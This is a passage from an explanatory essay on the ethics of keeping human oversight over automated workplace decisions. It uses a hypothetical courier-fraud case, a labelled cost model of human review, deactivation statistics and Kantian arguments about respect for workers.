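# Ethical justifications for keeping human oversight of automated workplace decisions

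## Which decisions about workers are automated, and what human oversight can mean

Employers use software to choose which applicants to interview, who works which shift, what a job pays, how well someone performs and, in some firms, who loses their job. An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score, ranking or recommendation that someone uses to make one. It may use artificial intelligence, such as a model trained on millions of past cases, or only a fixed rule, such as suspending anyone who arrives late three times in a month. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), covers both. Algorithmic management is the wider practice of using software to do managers' work, such as assigning tasks and monitoring, evaluating and disciplining workers. It began on the platforms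 that connect couriers and drivers with customers, and has since spread to ordinary workplaces.

Human oversight is any arrangement that gives people the power to check, change or stop automated decisions. Whether employers should keep it, and for which decisions, depends partly on how often the software goes wrong. It also depends on what employers owe the people they manage, which they cannot determine by improving the software.

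### The decisions, in the order a worker meets them

The first of these decisions is the screening of job applicants. Screening software takes in CVs, answers on application forms, test results and sometimes recorded interviews, and produces a score, a ranked shortlist or a rejection. A recruiter may never read the application of someone ranked 400th out of 500, even if the employer regards the software as only an aid to its recruiters.

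After hiring, software may allocate workers' shifts and tasks. Most scheduling systems work from the employer's constraints, which *Algorithmic management isn’t the problem* (2025), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, lists as coverage rules, predicted demand and cost ceilings. The system then produces a roster or, on a platform, offers a single delivery to a single courier. CEPS points out that no technical barrier prevents an employer from adding minimum rest periods or preferred weekly hours to the same calculation. Some of what looks like the software's decision is therefore a choice a person made earlier, when deciding what it should optimise.

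Automated systems can use the same data to set pay. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, gives as the standard example the ride-hailing company Uber, whose systems use demand and drivers' performance scores to adjust work assignments and pay in real time. In conventional jobs, pay tends to be less closely tied to such data, and the system may award a bonus, or points and prizes for meeting a target.

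Rating systems turn completion times, output, customer reviews and records of device activity into a score or a leaderboard rank. Much of this data comes from continuous monitoring. *Algorithmic control*, by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, presents a survey of online platform workers in which three-quarters reported constant time tracking and half reported surveillance of their screens. Scores tend to leave out work that is hard to measure, and Konjen gives mentoring, informal leadership and creative work as examples.

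Software used to discipline workers draws on ratings, attendance records or complaints to issue a warning, cancel a shift or recommend that a manager take action. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, include such recommendations among the increasingly common uses of algorithms at work, alongside setting shifts and assessing performance.

Automation extends to dismissal. In ordinary employment, the software usually produces a ranking or a list of names. Current and former employees of Meta have sued the company over a round of layoffs, and ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* quotes their court filing, which alleges that Meta selected people using keystroke data, dashboards tracking staff use of AI tools, and algorithmically assisted performance rankings. The equivalent on platforms is deactivation, which means closing or suspending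 a worker's account. This ends or interrupts their work, and software can do it in seconds.

These stages affect one another. A low rating can lead to fewer shifts and so to less pay, and a run of low ratings can end in dismissal. A data error at the rating stage may therefore harm a worker two or three steps later, when the manager who sees the number doesn't know where it came from.

### How common these systems are

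The highest figures come from employers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a survey in 2025 of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. American firms also use more of the tools, with over three-quarters of US managers reporting ten or more of the 15 uses on the OECD's list. Tools with harsher consequences are rarer. Across all six countries, 14% of managers reported software that sanctions poor performance, compared with 23% for software that rewards good performance.

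The totals depend a good deal on the definition. The OECD counts a firm that has any one of the 15 uses, including software that only collects data about workers, so a firm with only an electronic time clock would qualify.

Workers themselves report much less. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a telephone survey of 70,316 people across all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and put a narrower question: do automatic systems, with little or no human input, sometimes do things that managers normally do? Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, give these shares of EU workers who said yes:

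| What the software does | Share of EU workers |
|---|---|
| Sets rosters or shift hours | 24% |
| Allocates tasks | 21% |
| Gives instructions that the worker must follow | 10% |
| Sets the speed of work | 5% |
| Awards points, prizes or stars | 13% |
| Ranks workers against colleagues | 12% |
| Allocates work by customer ratings | 4% |
| Can cancel or suspend shifts after a low score | 7% |

The rates differ widely between countries. Software sets the hours of 32% of workers in Spain and 10% in Greece. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found the most intense algorithmic management among people whose only digital tool at work is a mobile device. This looks a lot like platform work carried over into regular jobs.

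The most recent numbers come from a Flash Eurobarometer, a quick poll for the European Commission, published in October 2026. It covered small and medium-sized companies, as well as "mid-caps", which are somewhat above the usual size limit for a medium-sized business. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42% of these companies used AI or algorithmic management and another 21% planned to. The most common use was customer service, at 47%, followed by performance monitoring at 36%, with planning and staff scheduling at 30%. EUbusiness presents the monitoring figure as a share of all the firms interviewed, but The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* gives all three as shares of the firms that use such tools. The Brussels Times must be right, because 47% of all firms cannot use the tools for customer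 service if only 42% use them at all. About 15% of the companies polled would therefore use them for performance monitoring and about 13% for scheduling.

In the same poll, 90% of companies said that people take the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. Yet a quarter of EU workers say that software sets their hours. The poll covered smaller firms, while the workers came from firms of every size, but a manager who publishes a roster drawn up by software can also truthfully say that she decided. The EDPS argues that a process is in effect automated if someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to grade suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say but frequently followed the grade. The 90% figure shows who makes the final decision in these companies, but not necessarily whose judgement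 determined the result.

None of the three surveys gives a figure for automated hiring or dismissal, the two decisions with the highest stakes. The OECD's list of 15 uses and the Joint Research Centre's eight questions cover neither.

### A flagged courier and four forms of oversight

A hypothetical delivery platform uses software to detect fraud, such as couriers marking an order as delivered and keeping the food. When location traces, delivery photographs and customer complaints form a suspicious pattern, the software flags the courier and proposes closing the account. It flags 1,000 accounts a year, or roughly four every working day. Some of these couriers are stealing, but other cases are wrong flags, in which the system proposes action against a worker who does not deserve it. On the day a courier is flagged, nobody at the platform knows whether the flag is wrong.

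Ines is one of the 1,000. Three customers complained in a single week that their meals never came, and her location trace stops about 80 metres short of each address. All three live in a new block of flats. The app's map puts the door on the wrong side of the building, so Ines has been leaving the meals in a lobby that the residents do not use.

What happens to Ines depends on which form of oversight the platform has chosen. Under human decision, a person decides, with or without information from software. A manager receives the complaints and the traces, perhaps with a fraud score, and has to work out what they amount to and what, if anything, to do. Under human approval, the software proposes closing the account, but nothing takes effect until a person agrees, so Ines keeps working in the meantime. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a required approval as a gate,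 because the process produces no decision without the human contribution. Human decision is a gate in the same sense. The practical difference is that a manager who decides starts with an undecided case, while a person who approves starts with a proposed conclusion and can accept it with a click.

Under review on request, the software decides and a person reconsiders if the worker asks. The platform closes Ines's account that evening and sends her a message with a link. If she uses it, someone opens her file and may notice the map. She earns nothing while she waits, and a courier who misses the message or cannot write a persuasive complaint in the platform's language gets no review. The option changes a great deal if the platform holds each closure for two weeks and lets the courier object first. Baum and Laux consider the length of the delay less important than whether a person can step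 in before the decision takes effect. They use the term "switch" for a power to veto, because the process runs unless someone intervenes.

Under aggregate oversight, software decides individual cases and people check the overall pattern of results. Nobody reviews Ines's case, but once a month an analyst sorts the closures by district, length of service or nationality, sees a cluster around one new building and has the map corrected. This doesn't help Ines unless the analyst also reopens old cases, because a periodic audit, as Baum and Laux note, alters only future decisions. But it can reveal patterns that no single file shows. For example, a reviewer who reads four cases a day is unlikely to notice that closures fall mostly on recent migrants. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) accordingly separates real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which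 works on results collected over days or weeks and can lead to retraining or redesign.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a common set of terms for human oversight: a human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and handles exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. But people use "in the loop" loosely. Baum and Laux found it applied even to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation, which is very different from a manager who must approve every hire. An employer can clarify what a vendor means by asking what happens to the worker if no human does anything.

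An employer can combine these types of oversight. The platform might require human approval for permanent closures, offer review on request for one-day suspensions, and use aggregate oversight for both. Each type still needs testing because human review often fails in practice.

### Four kinds of ethical argument

Employers seldom explain why a human should oversee automated decisions. In *Ethical digitalisation at work*, a Eurofound study of how companies adopt new technology, Riso, Adăscăliței and Rodríguez Contreras (2023) found that firms tended to have no explicit policies on the ethical issues the technology raises, and that their technical procedures or training only loosely included principles such as human oversight. Moral philosophy offers four main justifications for this oversight.

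A utilitarian judges an arrangement by its results for everyone it affects. Here those results include Ines's lost income, customers going hungry, the damage thieves do to honest couriers' reputation, and the cost of paying reviewers. A utilitarian would keep the human reviewers if doing so produces more good than harm overall.

Deontological arguments are based instead on what people owe each other. According to these arguments, some duties apply even when breaking them would produce slightly better results overall. In the platform's case, the question is whether Ines is owed a reason, a hearing, or a decision by someone who has actually considered her.

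Arguments from justice are about how people fare relative to one another and who holds power over whom. They concern whether wrong flags harm some groups more than others, whether every courier gets the same chance to reply, and whether the platform can end someone's livelihood without any check on its power.

Virtue ethics asks what a person of good character would do in the manager's place, and what habits an organisation encourages in its staff. Its central idea here is practical wisdom, the learned ability to see what matters in a particular case and act well on it. A manager who doesn't handle cases like Ines's may lose that ability or never acquire it.

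### Reasons that would survive a perfect machine

One reason to keep a human reviewer is that they might catch the fraud software's mistakes, such as flagging an innocent courier because the map misplaced a door. This reason weakens as the software improves, and it would disappear if the software never flagged an innocent courier. It can even become a reason against review if reviewers clear more thieves than innocent couriers. It also does not strictly require a person, since a second program that checked the map could catch the same error.

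Other reasons for human oversight would remain. Someone who believes that a worker about to lose her income should be able to demand a justification from a human being will believe that guilty couriers should be able to do so too. Concerns about a platform holding unchecked power over thousands of people would also remain, however accurately it used that power, as would concerns about what happens to managers who stop using their own judgment.

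How much of the case for human oversight would survive a perfect system depends on what "perfect" means. A flawless detector could establish that a courier kept a €12 meal, but a person would still have to decide whether someone with a clean five-year record should lose his account over it, either case by case or in advance, as a rule that the software applies. A machine that was perfect in the stronger sense would get that decision right too. A strict utilitarian would then see no use for the human unless couriers minded the absence or something else of value was lost, while someone who thinks couriers are owed a hearing would still insist on one.

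The distinction also affects how an employer should measure oversight. Gaube and colleagues assess its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the system. This measure suits the reasons for oversight that depend on error, but it captures the others only if being dismissed unheard counts as a harm in itself. A platform that tracks only mistaken closures has in effect decided that it does not. On that platform, a reviewer who corrected every wrong flag but never explained a decision to any courier would score perfectly, even though a courier who had stolen a meal would have nobody to ask why he lost his job over it.

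## Estimating whether human review prevents more harm than it causes

For a utilitarian, human review is justified only if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of reviewers' wages and the harm from their mistakes, such as clearing a courier who goes on stealing meals. Utilitarians count everyone's losses equally, so a platform using this test has to give a courier's hardship the same weight as an equal loss to its customers or owners.

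### The net benefit of one review

Suppose the delivery platform would otherwise close every account its software flags, and now requires a person to approve each closure first. Six quantities determine whether this helps:

- e is the share of flags that are wrong
- s is the share of wrong flags that the reviewer catches
- r is the share of correct flags that the reviewer wrongly reverses
- L is the harm of a wrongful closure
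- M is the harm of keeping someone who should go
- c is the cost of one review

Any given flag is wrong with probability e. When it is, the reviewer notices with probability s and spares the courier a harm of L, so review prevents e·s·L of harm per flag on average. The flag is correct with probability 1 − e. The reviewer then reverses it by mistake with probability r, which causes harm M. Every review costs c, whatever the outcome. The net benefit per flag is:

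e·s·L − (1 − e)·r·M − c

The following figures are invented. The platform issues 1,000 flags a year, and 10% of them are wrong. A wrongful closure causes €15,000 of harm, keeping someone who should be removed causes €4,000, and each review costs €60. A careful reviewer catches 60% of the wrong flags and wrongly reverses 5% of the correct ones. A reviewer who approves almost every flag catches 5% of the wrong ones and reverses 1% of the correct ones.

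| | Careful reviewer | Reviewer who approves almost everything |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags caught, out of 100 | 60 | 5 |
| Correct flags wrongly reversed, out of 900 | 45 | 9 |
| Harm prevented | €900,000 | €75,000 |
| Harm added | €180,000 | €36,000 |
| Cost of 1,000 reviews | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Net result | €660,000 gain | €21,000 loss |

Both reviewers use the same software under the same rule, so a regulator who checks only whether a human approves each closure cannot tell them apart. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, can lead the first reviewer to behave like the second.

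The €21,000 loss assumes that the platform pays for €60 of working time even if nobody spends it reading the file. If the click cost less than €39, there would be a small gain, but 95 of the 100 innocent couriers would still lose their accounts.

Reversing more cases doesn't solve the problem by itself. A reviewer who tossed a coin would reverse 50 of the wrong flags, nearly as many as the careful reviewer, but would also clear 450 of the 900 correctly flagged couriers, for a net loss of €1.11 million.

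### Break-even error rates

How often must the software be wrong before review is worth paying for? Setting the net benefit to zero and solving for e gives the break-even error rate:

e = (r·M + c) / (s·L + r·M)

The numerator is the average cost of a review when the flag is correct. The careful reviewer has a 5% chance of doing €4,000 of harm, which averages €200, and the €60 fee brings the total to €260. The denominator is how much better the average result of a review is when the flag is wrong than when it is correct. When the flag is wrong, the careful reviewer has a 60% chance of preventing €15,000 of harm, which averages €9,000, and avoids the €200 average harm, for a difference of €9,200. Dividing €260 by €9,200 gives 2.8%. For the reviewer who approves almost everything, €100 divided by €790 gives 12.7%.

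The careful reviewer is therefore worth employing if more than about 28 flags in 1,000 are wrong, and the other reviewer only if more than about 127 are. On this platform 100 are wrong, so the careful reviewer produces a gain and the other a loss.

The formula compares review with automatic closure, which may itself be a bad policy. Without a reviewer, closing a flagged account does more harm than ignoring the flag when e·L exceeds (1 − e)·M. With these values of L and M, this happens when more than about 21% of flags are wrong. A platform whose flags are wrong more often than that should stop treating a flag as sufficient grounds for closure, whether or not it can afford reviewers.

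### How often real deactivations are wrong

The closest evidence on e is counts of workers who lost an account and got it back. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) includes a survey of 127 platform workers in Texas. Forty of them had lost access to an account at least once, and nearly half of the 40 said the platform eventually cleared them. Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign of a high error rate. But the workers were not a random sample, and people whom a platform had permanently removed, perhaps for good reason, were probably less likely to take part. The result may also be biased in the other direction, because over a third of the deactivated workers could not work out how to appeal.

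Seattle has better records. From July 2021 to January 2023, a centre run by the local Drivers Union helped Uber and Lyft drivers contest deactivations. *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) analyses about 1,400 of these cases. *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) reports that about 80% of the drivers who had the union's help got their accounts back. But over half of the deactivations concerned what the researchers called minor issues, such as an expired licence or a scan submitted instead of an original document. A driver who renews an expired licence gets back to work even though the flag was correct. Lyft objected that the researchers looked only at the centre's cases and ignored the other ways drivers could ask for a review.

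Figures on how often deactivated drivers in New York get back to work differ widely. Wishnia, in *NYC App-Based Drivers*, describes a survey of 341 deactivated drivers by the New York Taxi Workers Alliance and a civil rights group. Of the 154 who had appealed to Uber, 95% were still locked out. The Independent Drivers Guild, a rival organisation that Uber has partly funded, says that more than 4,000 drivers returned to work through its process in one year, or 90% of the cases it opened. Both figures could be right, because the survey misses most drivers who have already returned, and the guild's cases include late vehicle inspections and missing paperwork, which drivers can fix.

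These appeals may also leave out the cases most like that of a courier accused of stealing meals. Khafagy (2025) explains in *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* that the review panel Uber developed with the guild is for drivers who aren't accused of crimes such as theft or assault. Washington State's appeals agreement has similar exclusions, including fraud, harassment and drunk driving, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*. The drivers' union there says it helped nearly 2,000 unfairly deactivated drivers return to work in a year (The Stand, 2025), but that count is probably weak evidence about fraud flags.

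The lowest figure is from Chicago. Walk-Morris (2026), in *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs*, cites city data showing that fewer than 4% of the more than 30,000 drivers removed from rideshare platforms got their accounts back. It is tempting to conclude that the companies were right 96% of the time. But the reversal rate, the share of the system's proposals that human reviewers reject, depends on three unknowns at once:

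reversal rate = e·s + (1 − e)·r

Suppose reviewers had looked at every Chicago case and reversed 4%. The system could have been wrong 4% of the time, with reviewers catching every wrong flag, or wrong 40% of the time, with reviewers catching one wrong flag in ten. In the second case, more than 10,000 drivers would have wrongly and permanently lost their accounts.

It is also unclear how many of these errors the software made. Uber told Yoon-Hendricks that humans control its evaluation process, and Amazon told Human Rights Watch that a human is always involved when it terminates a delivery driver. But in the Los Angeles Times' *New lawsuit alleges Uber is violating drivers' rights. Here's how* (2026), a lawyer for Californian drivers says that Uber either denies appeals automatically or gives drivers the runaround. If the companies are right, a human had already approved some of the wrongful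 closures, and the figures are partly evidence that reviewers miss many errors.

None of this gives an employer a usable value for e. A platform can find its own by taking a random sample of flags, including ones that nobody contested, and investigating each much more thoroughly than in an ordinary review. Counting complaints can't replace this sampling. Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026) reports that 249 workers had asked about the city's newer law for app-based workers since January 2025, and that staff had helped over 30 of them regain access. These figures don't give an error rate because they don't include the number of closures in the city or the number of wronged workers who never asked.

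### What a wrongful closure costs

In November 2020 the Texas delivery company Favor closed the account of a courier whom Human Rights Watch calls Lucy M., alleging that she had not completed a delivery. She sent photographs and location data showing that she had, and Favor reopened the account a week later. By then she had fallen behind on her rent, because Favor was her only source of income.

Most wrongful closures that anyone has measured last longer. In Seattle, the median suspension was 111 days among drivers who eventually returned to work, and 87% of the 134 drivers in the accompanying survey relied on the income for basic needs. Drivers may also still have debts after the income stops. In the New York survey, 88% of respondents had bought a car for the job. One reported losing $30,000 on a car and said a daughter had to drop out of college.

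A recent French survey, cited by Human Rights Watch (2026), helps to estimate L for couriers. It found that food delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux worked an average of 63 hours a week for less than €4 an hour after expenses. That is at most about €250 a week, or €13,000 a year, so the invented €15,000 is more than such a courier earns in a year. It is plausible for a permanent closure if the courier finds no other work, but too high for a 111-day suspension, which would cost about €4,000 in earnings. If L is €4,000 and the other figures stay the same, the careful reviewer's gain falls from €660,000 to zero.

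Lost earnings are only a rough guide to L. They overstate the harm in one respect, because other couriers deliver the meals Ines would have delivered and earn the money, and a utilitarian has to count their gain too. But that gain is divided among many couriers, while the loss falls on one household and can lead to rent arrears, debt or the loss of a car. Money also matters more to people who have little of it, and in the Texas survey, 44 of the 127 workers said they could not cover a $400 emergency expense.

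Losing a job can also damage health. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) followed men in Pennsylvania who lost long-held, steady jobs in mass layoffs. Their death rate in the year after the layoff was 50% to 100% higher than otherwise expected. Couriers usually have less pay and seniority to lose than these men did, but a courier dismissed for theft also faces an accusation that laid-off workers do not.

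The platform bears little of this harm. Lyft says that unnecessary deactivations hurt its business, and they do, but the company loses a driver it can replace. Suppose that replacing a courier costs the delivery platform €300 and that the platform bears all the harm of keeping thieves. With L set at €300, the careful reviewer leaves the platform €222 worse off per flag. A profit-maximising platform would then refuse to pay for reviews that leave everyone together €660,000 better off. Utilitarians therefore have a reason to prefer a legal requirement, or a charge for wrongful closures, to relying on the platform's own interest.

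### The harm of keeping someone who should go

The €4,000 figure for M suits a courier who steals meals, but not a driver who may kill someone. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Australia's Fair Work Commission ordered Uber to reinstate a driver who had faced three complaints of dangerous driving. Uber said its records showed him driving at 89 km/h in a 40 km/h zone on one of the trips. The commissioner did not accept Uber's reading of the speeds without adequate raw data, noted that the passengers had given no evidence, and gave weight to the driver's spotless record over 6,000 trips. Uber is appealing and argues that such rulings endanger passengers.

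If keeping a dangerous driver caused an average of €100,000 in harm, again an invented figure, the careful reviewer's break-even error rate would rise from 2.8% to about 36%. If only 10% of flags were wrong, review would then do far more harm than closing every account automatically, because the reviewer mistakenly reverses 5% of correct flags, which would cost an average of €4,500 per flag reviewed.

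It is hard to tell from the Australian cases how often r-type mistakes happen, since a commissioner can reinstate a driver because the company's process was poor, without finding the driver innocent. Information Age's *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving* describes another driver, whom the commission reinstated because Uber's notices were too vague to answer and its chatbot had sent "nonsensical" replies. The complaints against him included touching a passenger without consent. Uber often does not ask passengers for more evidence because it fears retraumatising them. If such a driver is dangerous, the reinstatement results partly from a weak initial investigation, and a better first review would have protected passengers as well as innocent drivers.

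A platform can also reduce both kinds of harm by suspending a driver with pay while someone investigates. This keeps a dangerous driver off the road and lets an innocent one still cover the rent. The extra cost is a few days' or weeks' pay per case, which is small compared with an M of €100,000 but could be excessive for a missing €12 meal.

### Formulas that beat managers

Research on hiring gives reasons to doubt that reviewers are as careful as the one in the example. Kuncel, Klieger, Connelly and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled studies that compared expert judgement with formulas as ways of turning information about applicants into predictions. For job performance, the formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with later results, against 0.28 for the experts', where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect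 one. The formulas did better even when the experts knew the job and the organisation. A formula gives each piece of information the same weight every time, whereas a recruiter may be more impressed by a good interview on one day than on another.

In those comparisons either the person or the formula made the whole judgement, so nobody was checking a machine's proposal. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied a situation closer to review, in which 15 firms introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test graded each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers made the final decision. New hires stayed about 15% longer once the firms had the test. But managers who more often chose a yellow applicant over a green one hired people who left sooner on average, even though these managers could also use what they learned in interviews.

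Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. They randomly assigned each applicant to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more job starts and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interviews and a standardised test, so the experiment supports letting software gather the evidence but did not test whether software should also make the decision.

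The tools in the 2013 and 2018 studies only added up scores, while today's AI models can read a whole file, so the gap between managers and software may now be wider. Utilitarians have to take this seriously, because if reviewers of fraud flags behave like the managers in the 15 firms, s will be low compared with r and the platform would do better to let the flags stand without review.

But the studies measured outcomes that mattered to employers or colleges, such as the performance of the people they selected or how long new hires stayed. They did not estimate the equivalent of L, the harm to a good applicant whom a manager or a formula wrongly rejected. A utilitarian could accept that the formula picks better staff and still need to know whom its errors harm.

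The reviewer's task can also differ from a hiring manager's. A manager choosing between applicants mostly weighs impressions that bear only loosely on how someone will perform. The person who opens Ines's file can look at a map and see that the door is on the other side of the building. A colleague can check that fact and whether it explains the complaints. The evidence against managers' judgement is therefore strongest where a reviewer would reweigh the signals the software used, and weaker where the reviewer looks for a particular fact the software never had.

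### Rare cases, repeated errors and trust

Researchers have recognised this exception since the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) started the debate. Meehl imagined a formula that correctly predicts how often a professor goes to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare in the data on past cases for the formula to account for them.

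Drivers' reports suggest that similar cases happen on platforms. Devins Baker had given about 18,000 rides for Uber when he received an automated message accusing him of reckless driving and his account stopped working. Baker told the Los Angeles Times that on his last trip he had braked hard to avoid a car merging recklessly, and that his passenger, who was not wearing a seat belt, had fallen off the seat. If his description is right, a record of the braking and the passenger's complaint could both be accurate but misleading. Another driver, Gregory Hardin, told Walk-Morris that Uber flagged his account for a login from a different device after he bought a new phone.

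The formula already includes rare cases, since each is a wrong flag that a reviewer may or may not catch. They justify reviewing every case only if there are enough of them and reviewers can recognise them. People tend to see exceptions more often than they occur, and managers may have done this when they overrode the hiring test. A platform could limit the problem by asking reviewers who reverse a flag to name the fact that the software lacked.

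Software can also repeat one error across thousands of workers, whereas different managers tend to make different mistakes. This uniformity may be an injustice in itself, but for a utilitarian, 60 wrongful closures with one cause are no worse than 60 with separate causes if the harm to each courier is the same. A shared cause may increase that harm, though. If several platforms buy the same fraud software, a courier wrongly removed from one may also be rejected by the others, which raises L.

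Automated decisions can also fail suddenly. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update flags 2,000 innocent couriers overnight. Automatic closure would do €30 million of harm, so preventing it is worth an average of €300,000 a year. Reviewers would probably notice a backlog of 2,000 files by morning. But a cap on daily closures would stop the damage just as well and cost almost nothing, so this risk justifies having a safeguard, though only sometimes human reviewers.

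The effects on trust are harder to estimate because they extend to workers whom the software never flags. According to a city report described in Streetsblog New York City's *'Really Precarious'* (2026), couriers rush and take safety risks because they fear losing their accounts. New York has about 80,000 of these couriers. In Texas, 65 of the 127 workers Human Rights Watch surveyed were fearful or very fearful of deactivation. If 5,000 couriers on the invented platform each gained €10 a year from the reassurance that a person approves every closure, the €50,000 benefit would more than cover the €21,000 loss from the reviewer who approves almost everything. However, they would be trusting a safeguard that hardly exists, and the benefit would probably disappear once enough of them had compared experiences.

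It is also uncertain how much human review reduces the fear. The New York report attributes the fear to the threat of losing work, which can exist whether a manager or a program makes the decision. Workers also don't always prefer to deal with a person. When Jabarian and Henkel gave applicants the choice, 78% picked the AI interviewer. But an interview is a chance to gain a job, and people may feel differently about a machine that can take one away.

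### What changes as the software improves

If the software made no wrong flags, the careful reviewer would prevent no harm and would still wrongly clear 5% of the flagged couriers. Review would then cost €260 per flag, or €260,000 a year. The argument from error weakens well before that point. If the platform corrected its maps and eliminated 70 of the 100 wrong flags, it would avoid €1.05 million of harm without any reviewers. Adding the careful reviewer to the improved system would be worth only €34,200 a year, compared with €660,000 before. If the remaining 30 errors were harder to spot and the reviewer caught 40% of them instead of 60%, review would make a loss of €55,800.

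Utilitarians should therefore compare review with other uses of the same money, including better maps, and be willing to review only some flags. Suppose the software is unsure about 200 of the original 1,000 flags, and these contain 80 of the 100 wrong flags. Reviewing only those 200 produces a gain of €684,000. This is more than the gain from reviewing everything, because only 2.5% of the other 800 flags are wrong, which is below the careful reviewer's break-even rate. The platform would still have to investigate a small random sample of the 800 to notice if a new building or a new kind of customer fraud raised their error rate.

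Better software may also lead employers to use it more. If the platform flags 10,000 couriers a year and only 2% of the flags are wrong, 200 innocent couriers face closure, twice as many as before. Yet reviewing every flag would lose €76 per case, since even the careful reviewer breaks even only when 2.8% of flags are wrong. A utilitarian would stop reviewing every closure and look for a cheaper way to find the 200, such as asking each courier for an explanation and reading only the replies that mention something the software could not have known. Any innocent couriers this missed would lose their accounts without human review, and on these figures the utilitarian would accept that.

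## Deciding what respect for the worker requires

A delivery platform whose fraud flags are right 98% of the time has little utilitarian reason to pay people to review every account closure. Suppose the software correctly flags Daniel, a courier who marked four orders as delivered in one month and ate them himself. It closes his account one evening and sends him a message that mentions the platform's terms of service. A careful manager who had studied the file would also have closed the account. Does Daniel have any legitimate complaint about how he lost his work?

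Deontologists who think he has a complaint have to explain what the platform did wrong when it reached the right result. Their explanation would also apply to Ines, whom the software flagged because a map showed a door in the wrong place. She has an obvious complaint about the error, and she may have another unrelated to the map.

### From Kant's rule to a human decision

The usual starting point is the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant's rule that we should treat people always as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Hanna and Kazim (2021), in *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*, build on a passage in which Kant contrasts price with dignity. If something has a price, an equivalent can replace it, but nothing can replace a person in this way.

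Kant's rule allows people to use one another, as when customers rely on couriers for dinner and couriers rely on customers for income. The platform can hire someone else to do Daniel's deliveries without wronging him, but it would wrong him if it treated him like equipment that had stopped working.

The rule also leaves open who or what may make a decision. Kantians often ask whether a person could rationally consent to the treatment, and Hanna and Kazim hold that nobody could consent to serving as a mere means. But Daniel probably could have consented to automatic dismissal for theft. Accurate software protects honest couriers from suspicion and costs less than a department of managers, so he might sensibly have accepted the scheme when he joined, much as drivers accept speed cameras. If so, Kant's rule alone is not enough to show that the platform wronged him.

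A Kantian who uses the rule to argue for human decisions has to add a premise about what treating someone as an end involves when an employer takes away their livelihood. It might involve responding to them as someone who has their own reasons and whose life the decision will change, and perhaps only another person can do that. Most of the disagreement is about this premise.

German constitutional law suggests a weaker requirement. In *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*, Orwat (2024) describes the "object formula", which forbids the state to make a person a mere object of its action. He cites the legal scholar Höfling, who would ask whether some compensating mechanism still secures the standing of a person in a dependent position. By that test, the software could close Daniel's account without violating his dignity if he had a real chance to answer, so review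 on request might be enough.

Some critics object instead that software fails to treat people as individuals. Orwat points out that what AI developers call a prediction often assigns a person to a category built from data about other people. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) replies that good human judgement also relies on generalisations, and that developers can give software evidence about the individual. But Huq accepts that the kind of evidence may matter when a decision assigns blame for something in the past. For example, if a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time, someone looking at the screen and someone who only knows the percentage can both believe that it is blue, but only the person looking would notice if it were red.

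Huq thinks this seldom matters for governments, which mostly use such tools to predict. A fraud flag, however, is an accusation about a past act. If the software flagged Daniel because new couriers in his district often steal, it would have flagged him even if he had delivered every meal. He would have a fair complaint despite his guilt, but the platform could resolve it without involving a manager, by using only evidence about his own deliveries.

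### Susienka's argument about moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, defends the stronger premise, that only a person can give the worker what respect requires. She argues that handing some decisions to AI would degrade people even if the AI always reached the same conclusions as human experts. Her main argument runs as follows:

1. Everyone has a claim to recognition respect, which means giving proper weight, in deciding how to act, to the fact that someone is a person.
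2. Some roles create further duties to particular individuals, such as a judge's duties to a defendant or a doctor's to a patient.
3. When someone in such a role faces a decision that will change the individual's life, recognition respect requires a person to bear the moral weight of it.
4. An AI system cannot bear that weight.
5. Leaving the decision to AI therefore denies the individual recognition respect, even if the decision is correct.

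Susienka takes the idea of recognition respect from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. It is different from admiration, and Daniel is still owed it even though he stole. Bearing the moral weight of a decision means understanding what it will do to the worker's life, endorsing it as one's own and facing the consequences. A manager who relays the software's conclusion has done none of this.

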